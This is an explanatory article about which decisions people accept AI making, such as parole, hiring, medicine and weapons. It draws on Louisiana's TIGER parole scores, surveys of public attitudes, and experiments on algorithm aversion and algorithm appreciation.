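# Which decisions people accept being made by AI, and whether experience changes that

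## What it means to accept a decision made by AI

Acceptance of AI decisions is people's willingness to let artificial intelligence make or shape a decision, such as who gets a loan, which patient stops a treatment or who leaves prison early. Researchers in psychology, economics and public opinion study it mostly through surveys. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, and nearly 60% of them relied on survey answers. Some researchers instead run experiments in which people choose between a human and a machine, or decide how far to follow a machine's advice. Acceptance differs sharply from one decision to another, and it also depends on what the researcher means by letting AI decide.

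Accepting a decision made by AI can mean many different things, as parole in Louisiana shows. The state uses a tool called TIGER to estimate how likely each prisoner is to reoffend. The corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it about a decade ago to work out who needed job training, therapy or addiction counselling. In 2018 officials began using the scores in parole decisions too, and board members decided how much weight to give them. Then a 2024 law made a low risk rating a condition of getting a hearing at all. ProPublica reported in 2025 on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old with a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote to say that a moderate score had made him ineligible. In 2021 the board had unanimously paroled Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar criminal history. The rule was still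 in place in 2026, when *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) described a governor who had largely ceded the board's power to an algorithm.

Opinions about AI deciding parole come from people in different positions, and they do not all concern the same arrangement. Alexander compared the score to "walking into a brick wall". Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the law, defended it as a way to make the system more efficient. Keith Jones, a former board member, asked, "Why have a parole board?" But he and two other former members did not object to the score as one factor among many.

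### The roles a person can have

Someone who hands over a decision of their own, such as which savings plan to pick, gives up some control but can usually take it back. A prisoner or a job applicant has no decision to hand over and could at most choose who judges them. A professional who receives AI advice, as Louisiana's board members did from 2018, keeps the decision but may see the tool as a comment on their skill. A citizen judges a policy that may never affect them, so they have little at stake in their answer. According to *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, a review of studies of automated decisions in workplaces, researchers first studied decision-makers and only later the workers affected by the decisions ("second parties") and observers ("third parties").

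What leads people to accept an algorithm's decision depends on their role. *Aversion to hiring algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022) studied both sides of a hiring decision in one online experiment. Participants in the role of workers did a set of tasks, then chose whether a human manager or an algorithm would decide between them and another worker. Other participants, as managers, chose whether to delegate their hiring decisions to the algorithm. Both groups tended to prefer the human. In the published version, workers chose the algorithm more often when they knew that it ignored their gender. Managers chose it more often after feedback on how well they had picked the best workers, because on average they had been overconfident. Details of how the algorithm worked did not change either group's choices. An online experiment is very different from a real job, but because the task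 was the same for both groups, the difference between them is hard to explain by anything except their role.

Interviews suggest the same. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), people who imagined an AI system ruling on their case wanted a human partly because a human can negotiate, and some felt devalued by a process without one. The professionals in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) had a less emotional concern. One, who worked in public health, called AI recommendations "just another piece of information for decision-makers to consider".

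### Four levels of human control

"AI deciding" also leaves open how much the human still does. In a two-wave survey of the Swiss public, reported in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) offered respondents four levels of human involvement, which work well as a general vocabulary.

| Level | Who does what | In Louisiana's parole system |
|---|---|---|
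| Human only | A person decides and AI plays no part | The board votes without TIGER scores, as before 2018 |
| Human decision with AI advice | AI suggests what the best decision might be; a person decides | The board weighs the score among other evidence, as from 2018 to 2024 |
| AI decision with human oversight | AI decides; a person always checks and steps in if necessary | Hypothetical: an official reviews every refusal and can reverse it |
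| AI only | AI decides independently and automatically | A moderate or high score ends the bid for parole, as since 2024 |

The level of AI involvement can differ between steps of the same procedure. Louisiana refuses parole at the "AI only" level but grants it by human decision, since a prisoner with a low score still goes before the board, which must vote unanimously for release. A survey item about "prisoner release" doesn't capture this difference.

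The same person can reject "AI only" and accept "AI decision with human oversight" without contradiction. They may believe that software makes fewer mistakes than a tired official and still want somebody to catch the cases where the file is wrong. In the Swiss survey, respondents rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make each of seven decisions, and separately picked the best level of control for each. In 2023, 52% of the ratings were rather unacceptable or not at all acceptable, yet 73% of the answers on control gave AI some part in the decision. The other 27% were "human only" or "I don't know", so at least a quarter of all answers came from people who rejected AI as the decider but wanted it involved in that same decision. Those willing to let AI decide mostly wanted a check on it, with 26% choosing oversight and 7% choosing "AI only".

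*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) isolates the effect of the AI's role better because it keeps the topic constant. Participants faced the same six scenarios with an AI they could consult and with an AI that would act, and they could refuse to use any AI. Their willingness to use one changed with its role.

### Acceptance, trust, reliance and legitimacy

Acceptance is a person's willingness to let AI make or shape a given decision, at a given level of control. People show it in what they say or what they choose. It is often confused with trust, reliance and legitimacy. Trust is the expectation that the AI will do the job properly. Reliance is a behaviour, the degree to which a person's own decision follows what the AI suggested. Legitimacy is the judgment that the decision-maker has the right to decide, so people ought to abide by the result even when they dislike it.

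Biały and colleagues complain that researchers use several of these words interchangeably. "Trust" appears more than a hundred times in the average publication they reviewed, though only about a tenth of the publications focus on it. Trust can lead to acceptance, as Baumann and colleagues note, but it is not the same thing, and each of the four can turn up alone. Take four imaginary people around one parole score:

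- **Trust alone.** A statistician is sure that the score predicts reoffending better than the board does. She has no part in parole decisions, would not let a score settle anyone's freedom, and thinks the state has no right to do so.
- **Reliance alone.** A board member thinks the score is poor and its use improper, and would scrap it tomorrow. With forty files left on a Friday afternoon, he follows it anyway.
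- **Acceptance alone.** A prisoner expects the board to be hostile and picks the score instead. He doubts its accuracy, denies that either has any right to judge him, and has no decision of his own in which to rely on it.
- **Legitimacy alone.** A citizen thinks the law is bad and the score unreliable, and would have voted against both. She still holds that an elected legislature was entitled to pass it and that officials should obey it.

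People's objections often concern only one of these. Jones objected that the score took "the authority and the power of the parole board", which is a complaint about legitimacy. Tony Marabella, a former judge who also sat on the board, described low reliance: "If someone was a moderate risk, I wasn't going to throw them out." Better accuracy might have changed how Marabella used the score, but it would not have answered Jones's objection.

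### How researchers measure acceptance

Studies most often measure acceptance with a rating scale. The Swiss respondents, for example, rated each decision from 1 ("not acceptable at all") to 5 ("definitely acceptable"). Scales are cheap and can cover whole populations. They record stated preferences, meaning what people say they want, and respondents face no consequences for inaccurate answers.

Choosing between a human and an AI makes people compare the two, which rating the AI alone does not. Someone may rate AI hiring 2 out of 5 and still prefer it to a manager they expect to be unfair. When the choice determines a payment or another real outcome, as it did for the workers in the hiring experiment, researchers call the result a revealed preference. Such studies come closer to measuring how people actually behave, but they usually involve small stakes and one decision at a time.

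Experiments on advice use a different design, the judge-advisor system. A participant gives a first answer, sees advice, and then gives a final answer. The usual score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a board member puts a prisoner's chance of reoffending at 20%, the AI puts it at 60%, and the board member settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.25, which means the board member moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the board member fully adopted it.

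*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) shows why a person's first answer matters. Suppose two people receive advice of 60% and both finish at 55%. One started at 20% and moved 35 of a possible 40 points, a weight of 0.88. The other started at 54% and moved one of a possible six points, a weight of 0.17. A measure based only on how close they finished to the advice would give both the same score.

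If people average their own estimate and the advice according to how precise they think each is, the weight also reflects their relative confidence in the two. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) derives that a weight *w* then implies that they treat the advice as *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. A weight of 0.5 means that they consider the two equally precise, and 0.25 means that they consider the advice a third as precise. Some weights fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Someone who starts at 59%, sees advice of 60% and ends at 62% scores 3, and someone who moves away from the advice scores below zero. Researchers commonly replace such values with the nearest limit, as *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) did in an experiment on savings advice.

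In yes-or-no decisions, people can't move partway toward the advice. For these, *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed participants the model's advice only when it contradicted their first answer, and let them switch or stay. Every version of this design measures reliance more directly than acceptance, and only in people who have a decision to make, so it can't produce a weight of advice for Calvin Alexander.

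Results on such different scales are usually converted to a common unit, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far individuals typically lie from their group's average). If people rate a decision 3.5 out of 5 when a human makes it and 3.0 when AI does, and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Even at a medium effect, the two groups overlap heavily. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher group outscores a random person from the lower group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Because *d* compares averages, it can be near zero even when some people strongly prefer AI and others strongly prefer humans.

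### Where the research began

The debate over formulas and experts is older than modern AI, and parole was one of its first subjects. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. For each man, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and type of offence, were favourable. Extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compare this count with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were right in 85% and 80% of their predictions of success, against 76% for the count, but in 30% and 51% of their predictions of failure, against 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also set doubtful cases aside, while the count had to cover everyone.

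The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book and found that the statistical method almost always did as well as the clinician or better. Four decades later, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equally accurate in 64, and the human was clearly more accurate in 8. (The threshold for a clear difference was 0.1 on the paper's own scale, not Cohen's *d*, which equals the gap between 50% and 60% correct.) In most of the studies, the humans had more information than the formula.

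Most professionals kept using their own judgment anyway, so the question shifted from accuracy to acceptance. In 1986 Meehl listed reasons for the resistance, including ignorance of the evidence, fear for jobs, injured self-image, and the feeling that an equation treats a person "as an it rather than as a thou". Meehl had taken a side in the dispute and was giving his opinion, not measurements, but most of his reasons have little to do with whether the formula works.

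These researchers often called very simple methods algorithmic. Grove and Meehl counted even a cut-off on a single variable. TIGER is similarly simple. LSU's account of newer versions in development refers to logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. By contrast, *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reported that on December 1, 2026, Michigan planned to start testing a prisoner classification system that analyses data continually. In studies from before about 2022, "algorithm" often means a simple model or one that the researchers never described. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, participants may well picture a system that talks. So an older finding of algorithm aversion, the preference for a human judge over an algorithm that does at least as well, needs fresh evidence before anyone applies it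 to the AI of 2026.

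## Which decisions people say AI may make

Most surveys of acceptance cover only a few decisions, so it is hard to tell how any one decision ranks among the full range. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered 100 items. Eighty describe uses of AI, half of them personal and half by organisations, and twenty describe how people treat AI itself. The 589 participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each rated 12 randomly drawn items from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 7 ("completely acceptable"), where 4 is neutral. Each item therefore got about 70 ratings, so a gap of half a point between two items may be due to chance.

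The table gives a selection, with the share of participants who called each use risky and the share who thought it would benefit someone.

| Use of AI | Average rating (1–7) | Risky | Benefits someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with daily office tasks | 5.88 | 15% | 76% |
| Create staff work schedules | 5.70 | 13% | 83% |
| Detect fraud in financial transactions | 5.60 | 33% | 67% |
| Handle customer service without human involvement | 5.12 | 22% | 67% |
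| Monitor public spaces for crime | 4.35 | 45% | 72% |
| Buy and sell stocks on someone's behalf | 4.00 | 78% | 42% |
| Triage patients in emergency departments | 3.75 | 68% | 39% |
| Make decisions about personal medical treatment | 3.73 | 77% | 35% |
| Issue traffic tickets automatically | 3.70 | 55% | 56% |
| Determine eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% |
| Drive a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 35% |
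| Diagnose mental health conditions | 3.10 | 82% | 30% |
| Decide university admissions | 2.90 | 55% | 47% |
| Make hiring decisions without human review | 2.73 | 64% | 45% |
| Judge small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 26% |
| Decide asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% |
| Fly passenger planes without pilots on board | 1.94 | 93% | 24% |
| Perform surgery without a doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% |
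| Set criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% |
| Decide on launching nuclear weapons | 1.31 | 94% | 8% |

The nuclear item had the lowest rating of all 100, just below the same item about conventional weapons (1.34). Of the 80 uses of AI, 51 averaged below neutral, 26 above it and 3 exactly on it. The highest rating, 6.01, was for thanking an assistant, which involves no decision by AI.

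People's ratings of AI vary widely within a single subject area. In policing and the courts, AI that watches public spaces scored 4.35, automatic traffic tickets 3.70, small claims judgments 2.64 and criminal sentences 1.85. Ratings seem to fall as the consequences for the person become more serious. The absence of a human doesn't by itself make people uncomfortable, since participants were comfortable with fully automated customer service.

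The items also differ in how much they leave to a human. The sentencing and hiring items specify "without human review", while the triage item mentions only "using AI". Participants could have pictured either AI advising a nurse or an automatic queue, which give AI different levels of control. Such differences in wording produced an odd result in medicine. Relying on AI for medical advice without a professional's input scored 2.98, yet using AI to make treatment decisions scored 3.73, although deciding goes further than advising. Participants may have reacted more to the missing professional than to whether AI advised or decided. The ratings are a good guide to the two ends of the list and a weaker one to the order in the middle.

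### Five qualities that predict the ratings

Eriksson and colleagues studied why people accept some uses of AI more than others. In a pilot with 120 people, they tested 12 moral considerations and kept the five that best predicted acceptance: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. In the main study, participants ticked which of the five applied to each of their 12 items, then rated how acceptable the items were. An item's score on each consideration, from 0 to 1, was the share of people who ticked that consideration for the item.

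The researchers then fitted an equation that turns the five scores into a predicted rating. For uses by organisations it is:

rating = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

The nuclear weapons item works out like this:

| Quality | Score | Weight | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.94 | −1.64 | −1.54 |
| Benefit | 0.08 | +1.05 | +0.08 |
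| Dishonesty | 0.38 | −2.27 | −0.86 |
| Unnaturalness | 0.62 | −2.62 | −1.62 |
| Reduced accountability | 0.64 | −0.99 | −0.63 |

Adding these effects to 5.92 gives a prediction of about 1.3, and the actual average was 1.31. Nearly everyone called AI control of nuclear weapons risky, but risk alone would only bring the prediction down to 4.4, which is still on the acceptable side. The item comes last because it does badly on nearly every quality, though it isn't the most extreme on any of them. Participants rated conventional weapons as slightly riskier, for instance, and a romantic relationship with a robot as far more unnatural.

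For personal uses, benefit had the largest weight, at 2.72, and reduced accountability made no reliable difference. For uses by organisations, reduced accountability mattered, but the weight of benefit was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. People also object to some uses as dishonest or unnatural, which a simple weighing of risk and benefit would miss. For example, only 19% thought it risky to use AI to make a dating profile more attractive, and 48% saw a benefit, but 84% called it dishonest, and its average rating was 3.23.

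Across all 100 items, the five qualities explained 91.4% of the variation in average ratings. The researchers calculated this figure by fitting the equation to 99 items, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for every item. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%. These figures are for ratings averaged over dozens of people. Only 36.7% of the variation in individual answers came from differences between items, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise, so nobody could predict one person's answer nearly as well.

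### Do the qualities explain the ratings or repeat them?

The same people ticked the qualities and then rated the same items. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI judge may tick "risky" and "dishonest" to match. The qualities would then partly restate the rating, and a high percentage would be unsurprising.

Eriksson and colleagues checked for this. For each item, they calculated separately how often people who found it acceptable and people who found it unacceptable ticked each quality, then gave the two groups equal weight. This keeps an unpopular item from looking risky just because more of its raters dislike it. With these balanced scores, the qualities explained 46.6% of the variation, slightly below the 50% threshold the team had set in advance for its main analysis.

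Circularity may not explain the whole gap between 91.4% and 46.6%. If people reject an item because they see it as risky, balancing the groups removes part of a real effect. Balancing also adds noise. With about 70 raters and an average of 1.31, at most five people can have found AI control of nuclear launches acceptable, and the balanced score gives those five as much weight as everyone who rejected it combined. The 46.6% is best read as the part that supporters and opponents agree on. The remaining 45 points could reflect perceptions that lead people to reject an item or perceptions that follow from rejecting it, and a single survey can't separate the two. An experiment could, for example by telling only some participants that a named official must answer for every decision the AI makes.

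Circularity is probably worst for benefit. The researchers correlated the two groups' scores across items, where 1 means perfect agreement about which items have a quality and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.69 for risk and 0.66 for reduced accountability, but only 0.20 for benefit. People who disagree about an AI use mostly see the same dangers in it but disagree about whether it benefits anyone.

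### Germany: benefit outweighs risk

That matters for the other large study of attitudes, because its main result is about benefit. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 statements on what AI will do within ten years. Each person rated how likely, risky, useful and positive 15 of the statements were. The researchers converted the answers to scales from −100 to +100, where 0 is neutral.

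| In ten years, AI … | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| drives cars independently | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| takes off, flies and lands planes autonomously | 37 | 14 | −7 |
| decides on medical treatments | 46 | 6 | −15 |
| decides who gets an important loan | 42 | −13 | −33 |
| administers justice | 65 | −26 | −43 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 58 | −30 | −46 |
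| makes political decisions | 63 | −31 | −50 |
| determines warfare | 66 | −23 | −51 |
| decides about our death | 51 | −43 | −51 |

Only 16 of the 71 statements had a positive overall value. Risk and benefit together explained about 96% of the variation in value between statements. Ten extra points of benefit were associated with 6.7 more points of value, and ten extra points of risk with 4.9 fewer. Participants rated AI that decides on treatment 25 points higher on risk and 26 points lower on benefit than AI that makes the diagnosis. Those differences predict a drop in value of about 30 points, 12 from the added risk and 18 from the lost benefit, and the observed drop was 31.

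Brauner and colleagues conclude that demonstrating benefits is the key to more positive attitudes. But the scales for benefit ("useful" to "useless") and value ("positive" to "negative") are nearly the same question, and across statements the two correlated at 0.90. The team also did not balance supporters and opponents. Those two groups agreed little about benefits in the US study, so the larger weight of benefit in Germany may partly reflect that people call useful whatever they already like.

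The statements are also forecasts, so a low value means that people dislike a prospect, which is slightly different from refusing permission. Participants thought many of the prospects they disliked were likely. They leaned towards expecting AI to decide on loans (+36) and hiring (+25) within ten years. For AI governance, 45% chose human control and supervision as the top priority, and 13% chose transparency.

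Although the questions differed, the order is similar in both countries, with weapons at or near the bottom, courts and hiring low, and practical help near the top. Pilotless flight is the clearest exception. It was among the least acceptable uses in the US study but was rated only slightly negatively in Germany. This may be due to wording rather than a difference between the countries, because only the American question said there would be no pilots on board.

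### AI alone or AI assisting

The polling firm YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adults around the start of April how AI compares with people who do various jobs professionally, a question neither team asked. For translating languages, 47% thought AI was better and 19% thought it was worse. The figures were 22% and 38% for diagnosing medical conditions, 12% and 50% for choosing job candidates, and 10% and 57% for judging court cases. Respondents expected little improvement in court cases over the next ten years, with 13% saying AI would be better than human judges by then and 52% saying it would be worse. This order resembles the order of acceptance, but the poll doesn't show why. People may reject AI judges because they expect bad judgments, or their dislike of the idea may lead them to expect bad judgments.

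Other US pollsters ask separately about AI deciding alone and AI assisting. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. Another 34% would let it assist with hiring, and 26% with parole. Between 45% and 54% wanted no AI in these decisions at all. So hardly anyone in this sample would choose Louisiana's current parole rule, under which a score alone can end a bid for release. Little more than a third at most would accept the earlier rule, which treated the score as one piece of evidence.

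The percentages depend a good deal on which answers a poll offers. In another 2026 poll by YouGov, 25% said they definitely or probably would let AI decide on their mortgage or loan without human oversight, well above the Rutgers figure for loans. The difference in answer options is a likelier reason for the gap than the difference in samples. Rutgers respondents could also choose AI as an assistant, and some who would have accepted AI alone preferred that. The loan was still among the most accepted tasks in the YouGov poll. Without human review, 65% said they definitely would not let AI fly a passenger plane they were on, and 55% said they definitely would not let it decide whether they get a job.

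Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 US adults by phone in March. Asked to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on a human alone, and 3% on AI alone. Eighty percent would refuse a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, however, AI that creates work schedules was among the most acceptable uses. There the AI is a manager's tool, not the manager, and respondents were perhaps judging a practice in general rather than picturing their own boss.

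Military decisions show most clearly how much the level of control matters:

- In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36% supported it.
- In the YouGov poll, 57% definitely would not let AI choose targets and fire weapons without human review.
- In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), which the polling firm carried out in February for a US technology policy think tank, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

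Some people can support AI targeting and still want a human to make the final decision, because AI can propose a target and leave the decision to fire to an officer. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 81% wanted a human to make that decision.

Young people are more accepting of AI than older people for some decisions and less accepting for others. Quinnipiac found that Gen Z, which it defines as people born from 1997 to 2008, opposed AI target selection by 69% to 24%, while the oldest generation narrowly favoured it. Gen Z also opposed military surveillance with AI, which most baby boomers supported. But Ipsos' *How Americans feel about AI shopping agents* reports that Gen Z is the generation most willing to let AI shop for them. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* reports only slight differences by age on everyday tasks such as proofreading, taxes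 and taxi driving.

Support is highest for uses in which AI analyses data and no individual is waiting for a decision. Pew Research Center (2025) found Americans fairly open to AI for weather forecasting and developing new medicines, and mostly opposed to any role for it in religion or matchmaking. In the same survey, 74% wanted AI to have a role in forecasting the weather and 70% in detecting financial crime (Axios, *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything*, 2025). Fraud detection was also rated highly in the study by Eriksson and colleagues. A fraud alert does affect individuals, but most people probably picture themselves as the victim it protects, not the customer whose account is frozen.

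### AI agents that act for a user

People who let an AI agent book, buy or negotiate for them hand over their own decisions rather than decisions about other people. Americans are cautious about this too. In a 2026 YouGov survey on shopping agents, 56% would not let AI shop for them and another 24% wanted to approve every transaction. Of the few who would let an agent spend independently, most would allow only small amounts. In YouGov's other poll, the most acceptable tasks for AI without oversight were negotiating the price of a major purchase and handling calls and messages, and only 28% would allow either.

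These answers seem to conflict with a rating of 5.74 for AI that manages grocery needs and places automatic orders, the second-highest of the 80 uses that Eriksson and colleagues listed. Groceries are cheap and repetitive, which explains some of the difference. The questions also differed, since Eriksson and colleagues asked how acceptable the practice is and YouGov asked whether people would do it themselves. Someone can see nothing wrong with a neighbour's automatic grocery order and still not want one. Acceptability ratings may therefore overstate how many people would hand over the decision themselves.

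People outside the United States also want agents to check with them. The Collective Intelligence Project, which collects public views on AI in many countries, surveyed more than a thousand people for *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission before handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising family logistics, even if asking made the agents slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error.

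### AI and elected representatives

In a later round of the same survey series, Global Dialogues, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited the 1,103 participants through Prolific in 69 countries. Two-thirds were under 35, and the group was more urban and more digitally engaged than the general population. The project says the poll is not nationally representative, so the figure can't be taken as the opinion of any country or of the world.

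Over a third agreed that AI would do better than politicians, but far fewer want to be governed by AI. One question offered several ways to make decisions for a community. Only 3.7% of participants most wanted to leave them to AI and 8.4% to another person, while 49.7% wanted to decide for themselves with an AI explaining the issues. For help with decisions on how to spend local taxes, 47.8% wanted AI and 28.0% wanted a human. Agreement that AI would do better than politicians partly reflects distrust of politicians, whom participants in the earlier round placed near the bottom of a list of who they trust, well below AI chatbots.

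Participants were most opposed to AI making decisions that bind other people. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. While 36.6% thought AI might decide better, 3.7% wanted it to decide. A different sample would probably have produced different percentages, but the make-up of the sample is unlikely to explain this tenfold gap because both figures come from the same participants.

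## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Some participants in the Global Dialogues poll ruled out AI sentencing even if AI decided more accurately, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also describes "softer" forms, in which people prefer humans in the abstract, without clear evidence of who performs better. Most survey answers can show only the softer kind, because respondents rarely learn how accurate the AI would be.

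Algorithm appreciation means that people give more weight to the same advice when they think it came from an algorithm than when they think it came from another person. It can coexist with algorithm aversion, which means choosing a human's judgment, often one's own, over that of an algorithm that is at least as accurate. Someone can take a program's advice more seriously than a stranger's and still trust their own judgment over both. Participants saw the algorithm make mistakes in only one of the two papers that made the terms popular.

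### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with much the same procedure. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer for a business school. They saw eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well the student had done, as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told them about a statistical model that used the same eight facts and drew on the records of hundreds of past students. The study then had three steps:

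1. **Practice.** The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants, each followed by the true result. Another made its own 15 forecasts and saw the results. A third group did both, and a control group skipped this step.
2. **The bet.** Everyone learned that they would make ten paid forecasts, each worth $1 if it fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.
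3. **The paid forecasts.** They made the ten forecasts without learning the results, then answered questions about their confidence in the model and in themselves.

The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average in the paid round, compared with 27 for the participants' own, so betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people less willing to bet on themselves. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both human and model forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

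People who had only watched the model were also less confident in it, at 2.5 on a five-point scale compared with 3.0 in the first study's control group. Confidence in their own forecasts barely differed between groups. People who were equally confident in the model and the human forecasts mostly bet on the human, so the model generally had to look better than the human to be chosen.

Some of the disappointment came from unrealistic expectations. Two of the studies used a different task, ranking US states from 1 to 50 by their number of departing air passengers. In the larger one, people with no practice expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got only 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got 2.

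The model in the admissions task was also not very good. If true percentiles are spread evenly, someone who answers 50 for every applicant misses by 25 points on average. In the first study's practice round, the model missed by an average of 23 points and the participants by 27. It was reasonable to lose confidence in the model, but the participants were wrong not to lose as much confidence in themselves, since they did worse than they would have by always answering 50.

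The model was clearly useful in the airline task. Its forecasts missed by about 4 ranks, compared with about 8 for the participants and 12 or 13 for always guessing the middle rank. Seeing the model forecast still made people less willing to use it, but the effect was smaller than in the first admissions study. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1, calculated from the published test results, it was 0.38 in that study and 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies. In the smaller airline study, the effect among people who had seen the model outperform the human forecasts was too weak to distinguish from chance. The model's quality may not explain the whole difference, because the airline studies also had online participants, fewer practice forecasts and a single paid forecast.

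In another study, people chose between the model and a different participant's forecasts. Seeing the model err made them less likely to bet on it too, but they still bet on it more often than people whose alternative was their own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues did not think seeing errors was the only cause of aversion. Many people kept using the model after seeing it err, and others rejected it without having seen it perform. Participants bet only once, after a short practice round, so the results can't show whether confidence recovers with longer use.

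*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, tested a way to reduce aversion. Participants again chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, but some could modify the algorithm's forecasts. Those who could were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm, and they forecast better as a result. The preference held even when they could make only very small changes. Participants seem to have valued having a say more than being able to fix errors, since someone who wanted to correct a faulty model would care how much they could change.

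Later reviews give this result mixed support. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found a small average improvement, with an effect size of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. But *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), which pooled more studies, found no reliable difference between systems with high and low user involvement. It defined involvement as anything from supplying data to adjusting the system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of letting people change the final answer.

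### The same advice under two labels

In the first experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was 163 pounds for everyone, one pound below the true weight. Half read that it came from earlier participants, and half that an algorithm had calculated it. Both descriptions were true, because the figure was the average of 415 earlier guesses.

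The average weight of advice was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people (*d* = 0.42). Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically move up 9 pounds for the algorithm and 6 for the people. The pattern held when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected participants to give advice from people 14 points more weight than advice from an algorithm.

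Appreciation weakened when the alternative was people's own judgment. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task but gave no information about past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Most still chose the algorithm over themselves, which fits the 2015 studies, where control groups that had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers had nevertheless cited the 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms.

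Experience in forecasting made a difference too. Seventy US national security professionals and 301 online participants answered four questions, including whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, which looks more like resistance to advice than aversion to algorithms. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. The professionals were also older and nearly all men, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

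In a further experiment, people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, but still underused it. Participants learned either that the advice came from one person chosen at random from 314, or that an algorithm had based it on the estimates of all 314. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. To be as accurate as possible, people should generally move halfway towards one other person's guess, a weight of 0.5, but give an average of 314 guesses a weight close to 1. Participants therefore fell short by 0.26 with the person and by 0.66 with the algorithm.

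| | Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015 | Logg and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What differed between groups | Whether people had seen the model's forecasts and results | Whether the advice carried the label "algorithm" or "people" |
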